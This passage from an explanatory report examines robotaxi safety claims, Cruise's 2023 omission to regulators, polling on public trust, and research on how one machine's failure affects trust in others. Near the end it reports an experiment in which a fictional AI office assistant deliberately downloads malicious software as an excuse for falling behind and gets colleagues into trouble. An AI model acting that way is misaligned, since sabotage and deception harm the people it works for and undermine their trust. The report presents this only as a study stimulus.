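Some of the former staff also said that before the Austin launch in June 2025, Tesla filmed the service area in detail and doubled its labelling staff in Utah to about 300 people, who mostly worked on making that one test go smoothly. Musk had said the software did not need this kind of local preparation. The preparation evidently didn't prevent Tesla from expanding to other cities, but if the account is right, the early Austin miles were weaker evidence of how the cars would perform elsewhere than Tesla implied.

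The investigation's statistical criticisms don't depend on anyone's memory. Tesla had counted its own crashes only when an airbag deployed, but compared them with federal figures for all crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. When Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, compared only airbag crashes in both groups, the tenfold advantage fell to about threefold.

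Even the threefold figure is probably too generous. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 for the average American vehicle, and newer cars of most makes have features that prevent crashes, such as automatic emergency braking. Tesla also counts a crash against the software only if the system was on in the five seconds before impact, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds. If a driver sees trouble, takes over and crashes ten seconds later, NHTSA counts the crash but Tesla doesn't. Drivers can also switch the system off when the road gets difficult, so they may be driving the hardest miles themselves. The safety engineer Phil Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, called Tesla's November 2025 report "marketing puffery".

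On 16 June, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA, repeating these criticisms and adding that Tesla may miss some of its worst crashes because a crash can destroy the equipment a car uses to report it (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They asked whether NHTSA had ever evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the data behind them, and why it let Tesla black out its crash reports. They also wanted NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage. NHTSA had already declined to change the order, which it describes as an early warning of defects rather than a way to compare companies. When Reuters asked about Tesla's safety claims, NHTSA referred the reporters to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising. The commission declined to comment.

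Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions. Its safety page argues that cars using driver assistance are best compared with other Teslas, because they belong to the same fleet and report crashes in the same way. This is a good argument, but the comparison shows a much smaller advantage than Tesla's executives have quoted. In the European submission, cars using driver assistance had 69 per cent fewer major collisions than manually driven Teslas on main roads, 50 per cent fewer on busier urban streets and 40 per cent fewer on local roads. They therefore went about 1.7 to 3.2 times as far between major collisions, depending on the road. The gap is tenfold only on main roads, and only in comparison with early Teslas that have no active safety features.

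The submission is also more candid than the advertising. Tesla acknowledges that the studies don't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that readers should not treat the results as showing cause and effect. People writing for a regulator's engineers have reason to admit such limits, since the engineers would probably notice them. Tesla was not always so careful with European officials. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* reports that a Tesla policy manager emailed Swedish regulators that the system could save 32,000 lives. That figure assumes that supervised Teslas replace every vehicle in the United States, including trucks and motorcycles. The Swedish agency replied that it would look behind the headline figures.

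Popa notes that Dutch officials approved the system in April 2026 but sealed their safety review at Tesla's request. Anyone who accepts that approval is trusting the regulator's judgement without seeing its reasons.

### Should people treat silence as bad news?

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, buyers should treat a company's silence as bad news, and that companies will then disclose even if no law requires it. This is an economic argument for not worrying much about what companies hold back.

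Suppose five robotaxi companies have injury rates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 per million miles, and none publishes its rate. Riders can't tell them apart, so they assume each has the average rate of 3. The companies at 1 and 2 gain by publishing. Riders then know that the silent companies average 4, so the company at 3 gains by publishing too. The last two average 4.5, so the company at 4 also publishes. Only the company at 5 stays silent, and riders can infer that it has the highest rate.

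The argument assumes that riders know each company has a figure, that they believe the published figures, and that all the figures measure the same thing. In this industry, they don't measure the same thing. A company with a mediocre record can use its own definition of a crash and its own comparison group to publish a flattering figure, rather than an embarrassing one or none at all, and the chain of disclosure stops. A regulator can restart it by standardizing the definitions and requiring companies to report mileage, as the two senators asked NHTSA to do.

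Riders also have to notice what a company leaves out. Few people have opened NHTSA's crash files, and fewer know that Ford fills in a field that Tesla blacks out. Even when people know that someone is withholding a number, they may not be suspicious enough. In a laboratory experiment that Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021, one player saw a secret number and could reveal it or keep quiet, and a second player had to guess it. Players with low numbers often kept quiet, and their partners guessed too high.

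Withholding crash details can also make a company's record seem worse than it is. Until May 2026, Tesla also blacked out the narratives of all its robotaxi crashes, the only driverless operator to do so. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, it did this to protect confidential business information. After Tesla released all 17 narratives, Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of them, though a few were worrying. Anyone who had assumed the worst would have been too harsh. A company may keep quiet out of habit, or because it fears lawsuits or doesn't want rivals to learn how its system works. Tesla's blacked-out driver-assistance reports may describe worse crashes, or equally unremarkable ones. Silence is a reason to lower one's estimate of a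 product's safety somewhat, but it doesn't prove that the record is bad.

### Cruise

Companies can also leave out part of a story while appearing to tell all of it, as General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, did in 2023. Cruise was then Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. That August, the Public Utilities Commission had allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides across the city at any hour.

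On the night of 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing a downtown street and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. The Cruise car's software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries.

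Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew the car had dragged the woman before the company's representatives began meeting officials the next morning. In those meetings Cruise played, or tried to play, the full video, but nobody from the company told the officials about the dragging. The firm concluded that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing that part. The DMV said the footage it saw ended at the first stop, and that it heard about the rest from another agency. Cruise disputed this. Reporters saw a version that ended before the dragging, and Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

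On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, and the Public Utilities Commission suspended its passenger service the same day. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. In December it dismissed nine executives and cut about 900 jobs, nearly a quarter of its staff.

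The financial penalties took longer. Cruise paid the Public Utilities Commission $112,500 in a settlement in June 2024 and NHTSA $1.5 million that September. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, bringing the total to about $2.1 million. NHTSA can now seek up to about $139 million for a related series of violations of its order. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

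Some of this harm would have happened even if Cruise had described everything at the first meeting. The woman would still have been injured, the software would have needed a recall, and the DMV would have had reason to think the cars unsafe, which was one of its stated grounds for the suspension. In August, the DMV had already asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine.

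The fines show the harm from Cruise's incomplete account most clearly, since all three were for what it had told officials or left out. Cruise also dismissed the executives as a result of the investigation into its dealings with regulators. The DMV's other reason for the suspension was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, a problem that even perfect software would not fix. Regulators have to rely on companies for much of their information, and Cruise had given them a reason to doubt what it said.

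It is harder to tell how much of the suspension was due to the crash and how much to Cruise's omission. The part of the crash that Cruise left out was also the worst thing its car had done, so the DMV learned of a serious defect and of the omission at about the same time. It might have suspended a company that had disclosed everything, though perhaps for less time. The closure of the business fourteen months later is harder still to attribute. Cruise lost much of that time while Waymo was expanding, and the loss of officials' trust surely slowed its return, but General Motors might have ended the business anyway because of the expense.

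Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials at Cruise, but did not find that the company's leaders had set out to deceive regulators. If that is right, a company can lose officials' trust without planning a lie, when everyone at a meeting assumes the video has shown what happened.

### Making it a crime to mislead the regulator

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it a crime for a company responsible for a self-driving vehicle to give the authorities false or misleading safety information, or to withhold information it has to provide. The company has a defence if it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Senior managers who consented to the offence can also be guilty. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or 14 years if the false or missing information concerned an increased risk that later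 led to someone's death or serious injury.

The longer prison sentence applies when someone hides a danger that later hurts somebody. An omission like Cruise's, which came after the crash, would probably fall under the lesser offence. The Act would also do little about the dispute over Tesla's statistics, because a company can publicly compare its cars with the wrong group without withholding anything from the regulator. The Act has separate offences for marketing that leads people to think a car can safely drive itself when it isn't authorised to. The government has planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

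### Does safety information change minds?

In *Anticipated emotions associated with trust in autonomous vehicles*, Avetisian, Ayoub and Zhou (2022) tested online whether what 105 American drivers read about safety affected their trust in self-driving vehicles. One group read that self-driving vehicles had 9.1 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.1 for human drivers. The other read that human error causes 94 per cent of serious crashes and that self-driving vehicles could remove it. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

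Those who had read the unfavourable text then watched a video of a self-driving car crashing into an overturned truck, while the others watched eight clips of cars avoiding trouble. This time, trust differed between the groups by almost 0.9 standard deviations.

The experiment doesn't fully support the conclusion that pictures affect trust and numbers don't. With about 50 people in each group, it would usually miss an effect smaller than half a standard deviation. The favourable text described what self-driving cars might do, while the unfavourable one described a record, so the two weren't real opposites. The questionnaires before and after the video also differed, and the second was about the situation people had just watched, so it is unsurprising that they trusted the car less after seeing it crash in that situation.

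Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan published three much larger studies in 2021, with 4,566 participants. People wanted self-driving cars to be far safer than the average human driver before they would use one, partly because most people think they drive better than average. Someone who believes this will see an 82 per cent reduction against the average driver as a smaller improvement over their own driving. The researchers found this belief hard to change and suggested that advocates of self-driving cars may have emphasised safety too much.

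A March 2026 poll by the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report surveyed 2,081 Americans about robotaxis. According to hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*, 53 per cent were unwilling to ride in one and another 26 per cent would not consider it. When asked to suppose that robotaxis were completely safe, 42 per cent were still unwilling and 22 per cent still would not consider it, so total refusal fell from 79 per cent to 64. CoMotion's *Robotaxis’ public opinion problem* (2026), which gives the wording as "100% safe", attaches the stronger answer, "never", to the 53 per cent, but this does not change the totals.

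Fifteen points is a substantial change, but no company could publish figures that justify the premise of a car that never crashes. Real safety data would presumably move fewer people. The other 64 per cent may still care about safety. Some may not have believed the premise, since such a car is hard to imagine and people can distrust a hypothetical question as they would a sales pitch. Others clearly had different reasons. Asked to choose between a robotaxi that was both cheaper and guaranteed safe and a taxi with a human driver, 32 per cent still chose the human. They may want conversation or help with their luggage, or may not want to put drivers out of work. CoMotion thinks people will become more comfortable as the cars reach more cities. If so, experience could persuade some people whom statistics don't.

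## How seeing and riding robotaxis changes opinion

In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February, 5 per cent said they ever ride in a driverless car. Of all respondents, 71 per cent said they would be uncomfortable in one.

Gallup found in October 2025 that 10 per cent of respondents had ridden in a driverless car, according to James, in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a survey from May, only 4 per cent said they had. The share of people who have ever ridden can hardly have fallen between the two surveys, so the difference must come from the questions or the samples. Some people may have read Pew's phrase "ever ride" as a question about habit, and some of Gallup's 10 per cent may have counted a trip in a Tesla with driver assistance on.

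Riders are such a small group that a few wrong survey answers can badly distort the results for them. Suppose 4 per cent of people have ridden in a driverless car and 3 per cent of the others mistakenly say they have. About 7 per cent would then claim to be riders, and two in five of those would never have been in one.

### What the national polls ask

The polls also differ in their questions and respondents. JD Power, a market-research company, surveys only vehicle owners, which leaves out many of the people who have the most use for a taxi. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) combines their answers on seven subjects, from riding in a self-driving car to buying one, into an index with a maximum of 100.

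| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 2026; 5,119 US adults | How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car? | 7% extremely or very; 16% somewhat; 71% not too or not at all |
| Gallup, reported by James | October 2025; US adults | Would you own or lease one if they became widely available in the next 20 years? | 19% would; 73% would prefer a car they drive |
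| YouGov | May 2026; 1,112 US adult citizens | Would you want to ride in one, given the chance? | 32% would; 55% would not; 4% already had |
| JD Power | April 2026; 2,898 US vehicle owners | How comfortable are you with seven aspects of self-driving? | 39 out of 100 |

Survey answers also depend on what the vehicle is doing and who bears the risk. JD Power found that 54 per cent of owners had high trust in a self-driving vehicle to pick up food, but only 31 per cent to carry children. Self-driving trucks scored 46 for moving goods, the highest score in the index, but only 16 per cent of owners were comfortable sharing the road with one. A person's opinion of one use is therefore a poor predictor of their opinion of another, even when the technology is the same.

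Britons were the most wary of the eight nationalities in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, published in November 2026, with 73 per cent uneasy about driverless cars. In two earlier YouGov polls of about 1,000 people each, 79 per cent of Britons and 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in driverless taxis, a small gap given that America has far more robotaxis. Across 31 countries, Ipsos (2026) found that 36 per cent of people said they would feel safe in a self-driving car and 36 per cent said they would feel unsafe.

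### Expecting driverless cars and wanting them

Between 2018 and 2025, the share of Americans who told Gallup that driverless cars would be common within five years rose from 19 to 31 per cent, but the share who would own or lease one stayed at 19 per cent.

People's answers about whether robotaxis will spread and whether they want them can easily diverge. News that Waymo has opened in another city gives anyone a reason to expect more robotaxis, including people who dislike the idea. To want one, people need to see some personal benefit, and many see little. In YouGov's May poll, the most popular advantage of a driverless taxi was not having to tip, which 45 per cent chose, while 17 per cent chose fewer accidents. Among the disadvantages, 59 per cent named the loss of drivers' jobs. People who worry about those jobs may want robotaxis less because they expect them to spread.

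Asking about ownership, as Gallup did, may also exaggerate the gap. Robotaxi companies sold rides in 2025, and someone who doesn't want to own a driverless car might still hail one. YouGov asked about riding and still found a gap, with 54 per cent expecting driverless cars to become widespread and 36 per cent saying they had ridden in one or were willing to. That was a single poll, so it can't show whether the gap has grown.

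Americans have also become less convinced that the cars are safe. In 2018, 28 per cent told Gallup that roads would be safest with all or mostly driverless cars. By 2025 that had fallen to 19 per cent, while the share favouring all or mostly human drivers had risen from 47 to 58 per cent. In JD Power's study, the share of owners who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43 per cent in 2024 to 58 per cent in 2026, but the confidence index stayed at 39. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher who works with JD Power on the study, said that public education and larger pilots would not be enough without published performance data and clear accountability.

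Some reluctance seems to be about timing. In YouGov's May poll, 65 per cent thought a car with an average driver was currently safer to ride in, and 7 per cent chose the driverless car. Asked about 50 years from now, respondents split 34 to 30. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* describes a similar pattern in London, where most people are uncomfortable with the cars but tend to think they will one day be as safe as human-driven ones. For people who believe this, waiting is sensible because they lose little and expect the cars to improve.

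The 65-to-7 split is still hard to reconcile with the evidence on Waymo, whose cars have had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. But YouGov asked about "a driverless car" in general, so respondents may have been thinking of a company with a much more limited record, or of a car on a snowy highway where no robotaxi operates.

People's forecasts about driverless cars are not very firm either. In Gallup's poll, 65 per cent expected the cars to be common within ten years, counting two of the answers together. In YouGov's, only 30 per cent thought they were already widespread or would be by 2049. YouGov's list of dates ran past 2200, which probably made 2050 look early, and 26 per cent said they weren't sure.

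Enthusiasm may have begun to rise recently. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025), a September survey of 1,164 people, 25 per cent were very or somewhat enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars. Eight months later the share was 32 per cent, a slightly larger rise than chance would usually produce with samples of that size. Gallup's two polls were seven years apart, so they would not show a fall followed by a recovery.

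### Riders and everyone else

Opinion differs most clearly between people who have ridden in a driverless car and people who have not. In *America meets the self-driving car*, Batur and Pendyala analysed the Transportation Heartbeat of America, a survey of 8,567 adults from February and March 2026. About 7 per cent of respondents, or roughly 600 people, had ridden in a driverless car. Nearly 72 per cent of those riders said they would feel comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car, compared with 21 per cent of non-riders.

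Pew found a similar pattern with a stricter measure. In *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026), 40 per cent of riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, against 5 per cent of everyone else. JD Power's *Skepticism to Advocacy* (2024) reported that 76 per cent of riders were confident in self-driving vehicles, compared with 20 per cent of the general population.

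It is tempting to conclude that a ride makes people comfortable, but comfortable people are also more likely to take a ride. The gap in the Heartbeat survey has two parts:

gap of 51 points = change caused by riding + difference that existed already

Riders were surveyed only after they had ridden, so the results don't show how much riding changed their opinion. Riding raised the share who felt comfortable by 12 points if that share would otherwise have been 60 per cent, and by 42 points if it would have been only 30 per cent.

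Riders' opinions of robotaxis probably differed greatly from non-riders' even before their first ride. In the Heartbeat survey, 12.8 per cent of people aged 25 to 44 had ridden in one, compared with 1.1 per cent of those 65 and older. So had 18.1 per cent of people with graduate degrees, compared with 3.1 per cent of those with some college or an associate degree, and men were more than twice as likely as women to have ridden. Young people, men and graduates are also more comfortable with the cars in general. An analyst can adjust for age, sex and schooling, but people of the same age and education still differ in curiosity and in how much they already trusted the cars. Few people who are frightened of driverless cars will book one, so the survey's riders include hardly any of them.

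Past riders were about three times as likely as others to trust AI-powered transport as more reliable, but just as likely to want a way to take manual control and a say for communities in how AI is used. Around three-quarters of all respondents wanted each of these. A few good rides may reassure people about how the car drives but not make them more willing to let the company operate without outside control. However, 28 per cent of past riders did not say they would be comfortable riding alone. Some may have had a bad trip, or gone with a friend who was keener.

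Even if riding caused the whole 51-point gap, it would add only about 3.6 points to the national figure, because 7 per cent of adults are riders. JD Power's index could therefore stay flat even if riding were very persuasive.

### People who live among robotaxis

Far more people see robotaxis than ride in them, so seeing them may affect public opinion more. An Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report poll of more than 3,000 Americans found that 52 per cent of those in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34 per cent elsewhere (Kothari, *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*, January 2026). Among parents, 30 per cent in Waymo's areas were willing to let their children ride in one, compared with 12 per cent elsewhere.

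JD Power's 2024 study, which covered 773 people in five cities with robotaxis, tried to separate the effect of seeing the cars from that of riding in them. Among people who had seen a robotaxi operating but never been in one, 34 per cent were confident in self-driving vehicles, 14 percentage points more than in the general population. The effect of seeing them may be larger than this, since the keenest residents had already become riders and so were not in this group.

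The effect may also be smaller, or zero, because companies choose where to launch. Waymo favours large cities with mild weather and state governments that will let it operate, and people in those cities may have been friendlier to the cars from the start. In July 2025, when Waymo served fewer than half of its present cities, Marist Poll asked 1,542 adults how likely they were to try a self-driving taxi. In big cities 31 per cent said very likely, compared with 13 per cent in small cities and 9 per cent in rural areas. Opinion also varies by region. In YouGov's May poll, 22 per cent of people in the West were very worried about driverless cars, half the share in the Northeast. The West has had robotaxis longest, so exposure might explain the lower worry there, but the lower worry might also be one of the reasons companies started there.

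In a June 2026 poll by a safety campaign group, Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere in the United States, 36 per cent of Austin residents considered autonomous vehicles safe, compared with 25 per cent in Dallas and 22 per cent in Houston, according to FOX 4's *Poll* (2026). Waymo was already serving Austin in January, but Kothari's list of its cities that month did not include Dallas or Houston. Austin is also a university town with a large technology industry, so it would probably have been ahead even without Waymo.

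Living among robotaxis doesn't always convince people that they are safe. Los Angeles has about 900 Waymo cars, by Bloomberg's estimate, yet when the USC Schaeffer Center surveyed 1,280 residents of the county between February and May 2026, only 9 per cent rated driverless taxis safe from accidents, the lowest figure for any form of transport. Residents gave other forms of transport low ratings too. Private cars got 27 per cent, and taxis with drivers, such as Uber and Lyft, got 12 per cent, which the researchers could not reliably distinguish from Waymo's 9. Robotaxis scored about a third as well as private cars. The ratio was similar in YouGov's national poll, where 29 per cent would feel safe as a passenger in a driverless car and 81 per cent in a car with a human driver. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but it gives no sign that Los Angeles residents have come to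 trust the cars' driving more.

Among San Francisco voters, support for driverless passenger service rose from 44 per cent in September 2023 to 67 per cent in July 2025, and opposition fell from 51 to 29 per cent, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) by GrowSF, a local advocacy group. Strong support doubled, from 19 to 38 per cent. When GrowSF asked supporters to explain their view in their own words, 30 per cent said the cars were safer than human drivers.

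The 2023 figure dates from the month after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, but before another Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) attributes some of the earlier scepticism to incidents of this kind. By 2025 Cruise had closed, so San Franciscans were judging a different set of cars. Part of the 23-point rise may reflect relief that the worse operator had gone, and that part would not occur in a city that never had Cruise.

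The city's approval looks milder in a San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters. According to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*, 42 per cent called self-driving cars a good thing, 18 per cent reacted negatively and 39 per cent had mixed feelings. In GrowSF's poll, supporters and opponents add up to 96 per cent, so many people with mixed feelings must have picked a side, and more of them probably chose support.

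### Comparing before and after

A better way to estimate the effect of a launch is to poll two similar cities before and after one of them gets robotaxis. The numbers below are invented.

| Support for robotaxis (%) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch city | 30 | 42 | +12 |
| Matched city | 30 | 35 | +5 |

Support rose by 12 points in the launch city, but it also rose by 5 in a city with no robotaxis, perhaps because of favourable news or a general liking for new technology. Subtracting the second rise from the first gives 7 points as the estimated effect of the launch. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The cities don't need to start at the same level of support, because the method compares changes.

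This comparison assumes that, without the launch, support in both cities would have changed by the same amount, which nobody can observe directly. If support in the launch city rose by 12 points but would have risen by 9 anyway because the city attracts young engineers, the launch added only 3. Earlier polls help, since two cities whose opinions moved together for several years before the launch would more likely have kept doing so without it. The assumption is weakest when a company picks a city because opinion there is already improving.

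The method also assumes that the launch has no effect on the matched city. If 3 of the matched city's 5 points came from residents watching videos of the launch city's robotaxis, its support would have risen by only 2 points without the launch, and the real effect in the launch city would be 10 points. A crash that made national news would cause a similar problem if it lowered support in both cities. The method also can't separate the launch's effect from that of local events at the same time, such as a long transit strike.

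Sampling error also makes the 7-point estimate imprecise. With a new sample of 800 people in each city each time, the margin of error is about 6.5 points, so the true effect could be almost nothing or as much as 13 points. Polling the same people both times would narrow the margin considerably.

There is no matched city to compare with San Francisco. JD Power's national index is a crude substitute. It rose by only two points between 2023 and 2024 and has not risen since, which suggests that a national shift does not explain most of San Francisco's 23-point rise in support. However, the index measures confidence, while GrowSF measured support for allowing the service. The comparison also can't rule out explanations particular to the city, including the end of Cruise.

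In Los Angeles, 5 per cent of residents had used a driverless taxi in the past year. If a similar share rode in the hypothetical launch city and only riders changed their minds, support would rise by at most 5 points, less than the estimated 7. Any larger rise would have to include people who only saw the cars or heard about them from others.

### Liking Waymo and using it

People may become more willing to use a robotaxi company even as the public's opinion of it falls. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that Americans' impression of Waymo declined during 2026 while consideration of it accelerated. YouGov's daily brand tracker measures impression as a general favourable or unfavourable feeling about a brand, and consideration as whether people would think of choosing it when they want that kind of product or service.

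YouGov's impression and consideration scores may come from different groups of people. WardsAuto's *Japanese automakers dominate top three US auto rankings* (2026) notes that in YouGov's 2026 ranking of car brands, impression was one of six components of the overall score, while the consideration figure came only from people likely to buy a vehicle within a year. If YouGov treats Waymo similarly, Waymo's consideration score describes potential customers, while its impression score describes a much wider public.

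Different people could account for the rise in consideration and the fall in impression. Of 100 people, for example, ten who always liked the idea might start considering Waymo because it has reached their city, while 15 who had never thought about it might form a bad opinion after reading about blocked streets or a crash. Waymo went from six cities in January to at least 13 by the autumn, so many people could ride for the first time, and many others had a reason to complain that they hadn't had before.

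Rising ridership does not prove that trust is rising, since a person may consider Waymo because it is cheap or the only car available at two in the morning. A city council deciding whether to admit another robotaxi company will also hear from people who never ride, and their opinion of the industry may be getting worse as ridership increases.

### From one operator to another

None of these surveys measured whether comfort gained with one company extends to another. Pew, the Heartbeat researchers and JD Power all asked riders about driverless cars in general. The riders' favourable answers suggest that people who have ridden with one company think well of the whole category, but a rider who has only used Waymo may picture a Waymo when answering.

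In 2024, JD Power came closest to testing whether trust in one company carries over to others, by asking about Cruise, May Mobility, Motional, Waymo and Zoox separately. People's associations with each brand differed between riders, non-riders in the five launch cities and the general population, and JD Power concluded that the companies' reputations were "somewhat insulated" within the places where they operated. This is some evidence that a company's good reputation among riders in Phoenix does little for it elsewhere, and so presumably less for its rivals. But JD Power did not report how riders of one company rated the others, which a direct test would need.

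Some of what people learn in a robotaxi also applies to other companies' cars. A passenger who doubted that a car could get through city traffic by itself learns that it can. The safety advantage of having no stranger at the wheel also applies to any driverless taxi, though not to a robotaxi with a human supervisor aboard. In the Los Angeles survey, 21 per cent of women considered driverless taxis safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13 per cent for services with a driver, while men rated the two about equally.

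Trust in the car's driving is harder to justify across companies. Worryingly, past riders in the Heartbeat survey were about three times as likely as others to say they would rather cross a road in front of a self-driving car than one driven by a person. Riding in a car teaches a passenger very little about how it drives around pedestrians. Waymo's record supports the riders' preference, with 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers had, but someone stepping off a kerb in Austin may be in front of a Tesla, and Tesla has published far less evidence.

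Researchers could test whether riding with one company changes trust in another by running an experiment in a city where both operate. They would recruit people who had never ridden with either, offer free Waymo rides to a random half, and later ask everyone how comfortable they would be in a Tesla robotaxi. Comparing everyone who got the offer, including those who never used it, with everyone who didn't would avoid the selection problem. If 40 per cent took a ride because of the offer and comfort with Tesla ended up 6 points higher in that half, riding with Waymo would have raised comfort with Tesla by about 15 points among those riders, assuming the offer alone changed nobody's mind. Asking about comfort with Waymo too would show how much of the trust a ride creates is limited to the company that provided it.

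## How one company's failure affects trust in others

More than nine in ten Americans have never been in a driverless car, according to Bishop, so most of them know the cars mainly from the news. Word of a bad crash can reach the whole country the same day, and people then have to decide whether it is evidence about one company's cars or about all driverless cars.

One company's failure is sometimes evidence about other companies' cars. If a car crashes because cameras can't see through fog, every car that relies on cameras may have the same problem. But if it crashes because its maker skipped a test, that has little bearing on a maker that ran the test. Outsiders rarely know the cause in the first days, when news coverage is heaviest, so how far they spread the blame depends on how alike they assume the companies are.

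### Blame spreads further among machines

People seem to assume that machines are very alike. Longoni, Cian and Kyung's *Algorithmic Transference* reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 people. In one study, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose state-funded home care had been cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the cut, and others that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to get such calculations wrong in Kentucky. On a scale of 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

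A similar gap of about half a point appeared in a sample matched to the American population and in another of people who had trained or worked in computing. Knowing more about AI didn't seem to narrow the gap. In a study of 502 people, those who did well on a quiz about AI and algorithms showed it as strongly as those who did badly.

Longoni and colleagues explain the gap with an old idea from social psychology, that people see more variety within their own group than in other groups. The researchers asked 300 people how much various workers belonged to the same group as themselves, and the answers averaged 5.34 out of 7 for human workers and 1.86 for algorithms. The 502 participants also thought that algorithms doing the same job in different states were more alike than people doing that job. In a statistical analysis, that belief accounted for 0.48 of a 0.67-point gap in expected failures.

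This is not proof, because people who already expect every algorithm to fail may call them alike for that reason. The researchers therefore tried to change the belief that algorithms are alike by telling some of another 403 participants that states used different contractors, whose algorithms had very little in common. The gap between algorithms and people shrank from 0.89 points to 0.19, a remaining gap small enough to be due to chance. A robotaxi company whose rival has crashed could often truthfully make the same point about its own software. But the participants had no reason to doubt the researchers, whereas a company has a motive for saying it is nothing like its rival.

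Human oversight also removed the gap between algorithms and people. In a study of 304 people, the average expectation of failure was 5.39 for a second algorithm working alone, 4.60 for a second person, and 4.30 for an algorithm that helped a person who made the final decision. If the same holds for cars, a driverless crash would harm the reputation of driver assistance less than the reputation of other driverless cars. This would be reasonable only if the human in the driver's seat is paying attention.

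These experiments were about government offices rather than cars, and participants answered within minutes of reading about the failure. The researchers compared a machine's failure with a person's, but did not include a case with no failure. The results therefore show that blame spreads further among machines than among people, but not how much one failure lowers opinion of other machines.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) compared how one assistant's misconduct affects judgments of others when the assistant is an AI and when it is human. Some participants read about an office assistant, either human or AI, that deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and got its colleagues into trouble. Others read about an assistant that downloaded ordinary software and did its job. Everyone rated how likely the assistant was to behave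 immorally, and how likely a wider group was to do so. In an experiment with 720 people, the wider group was chatbot assistants or human personal assistants. In a later one with 684, the assistant was named Ezal, and the wider group was all AIs or all humans.

The table shows how much higher the ratings for immorality were, on a seven-point scale, when the assistant had misbehaved.

| Assistant | Wider group | Rise for the assistant | Rise for the group | Group's rise as a share of the assistant's |
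|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Chatbot assistants | 1.90 | 1.19 | 63% |
| Human | Personal assistants | 2.63 | 0.82 | 31% |
| AI named Ezal | All AIs | 2.79 | 1.10 | 39% |
| Human named Ezal | All humans | 2.88 | 0.10 | 3% |

One bad personal assistant, whether human or AI, lowered people's opinion of such assistants in general. Blame toward the group rose by 1.19 in one case and 0.82 in the other, a difference small enough to be chance. People evidently overgeneralize about other people too when the category is narrow. With broader categories, about two-fifths of the blame still spread to all AIs, but hardly any spread to all humans.

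Manoli and colleagues suspect that people have too little experience of AI to have settled opinions of it, whereas their view of humanity is settled enough that one more bad person doesn't change it. If so, a single crash should affect trust in other self-driving cars less as people get to know more of them. The researchers didn't test this, or whether the effect lasted beyond the session. Their only scenario involved deliberate sabotage, which is more like a company misleading a regulator than a car misjudging a gap in traffic.

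In four experiments reported in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) again found that people generalize an AI's error more widely than a comparable human one. They attribute this to a different cause, the belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. That belief alone would explain why people expect a machine to repeat its own error. But to expect the same error from another company's machine, people must also think the two machines are alike, so both explanations are probably partly right.

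A self-driving car company can correct a fault in its whole fleet with one update, as Cruise did when it recalled the software in 950 cars, while a human driver who learns from a crash improves only their own driving. But the update doesn't fix other companies' cars. After a crash, the company that had it may be the only one known to have fixed the fault, so it is sensible to ask whether its rivals have checked for the same one.

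### Mistakes a person wouldn't make

Self-driving cars sometimes fail in ways that look absurd, like the Tesla robotaxi that backed into a pole or tree at 1 mile an hour. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue that people read too much into such failures because they judge AI as they would judge each other. Among people, failing an easy task is a sign of low ability. But when Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 3.5, an early version of the chatbot, 414 school mathematics problems, it did no better on the ones people found easy than on the ones they found hard. It still got 82 per cent right overall, against 67 per cent for people.

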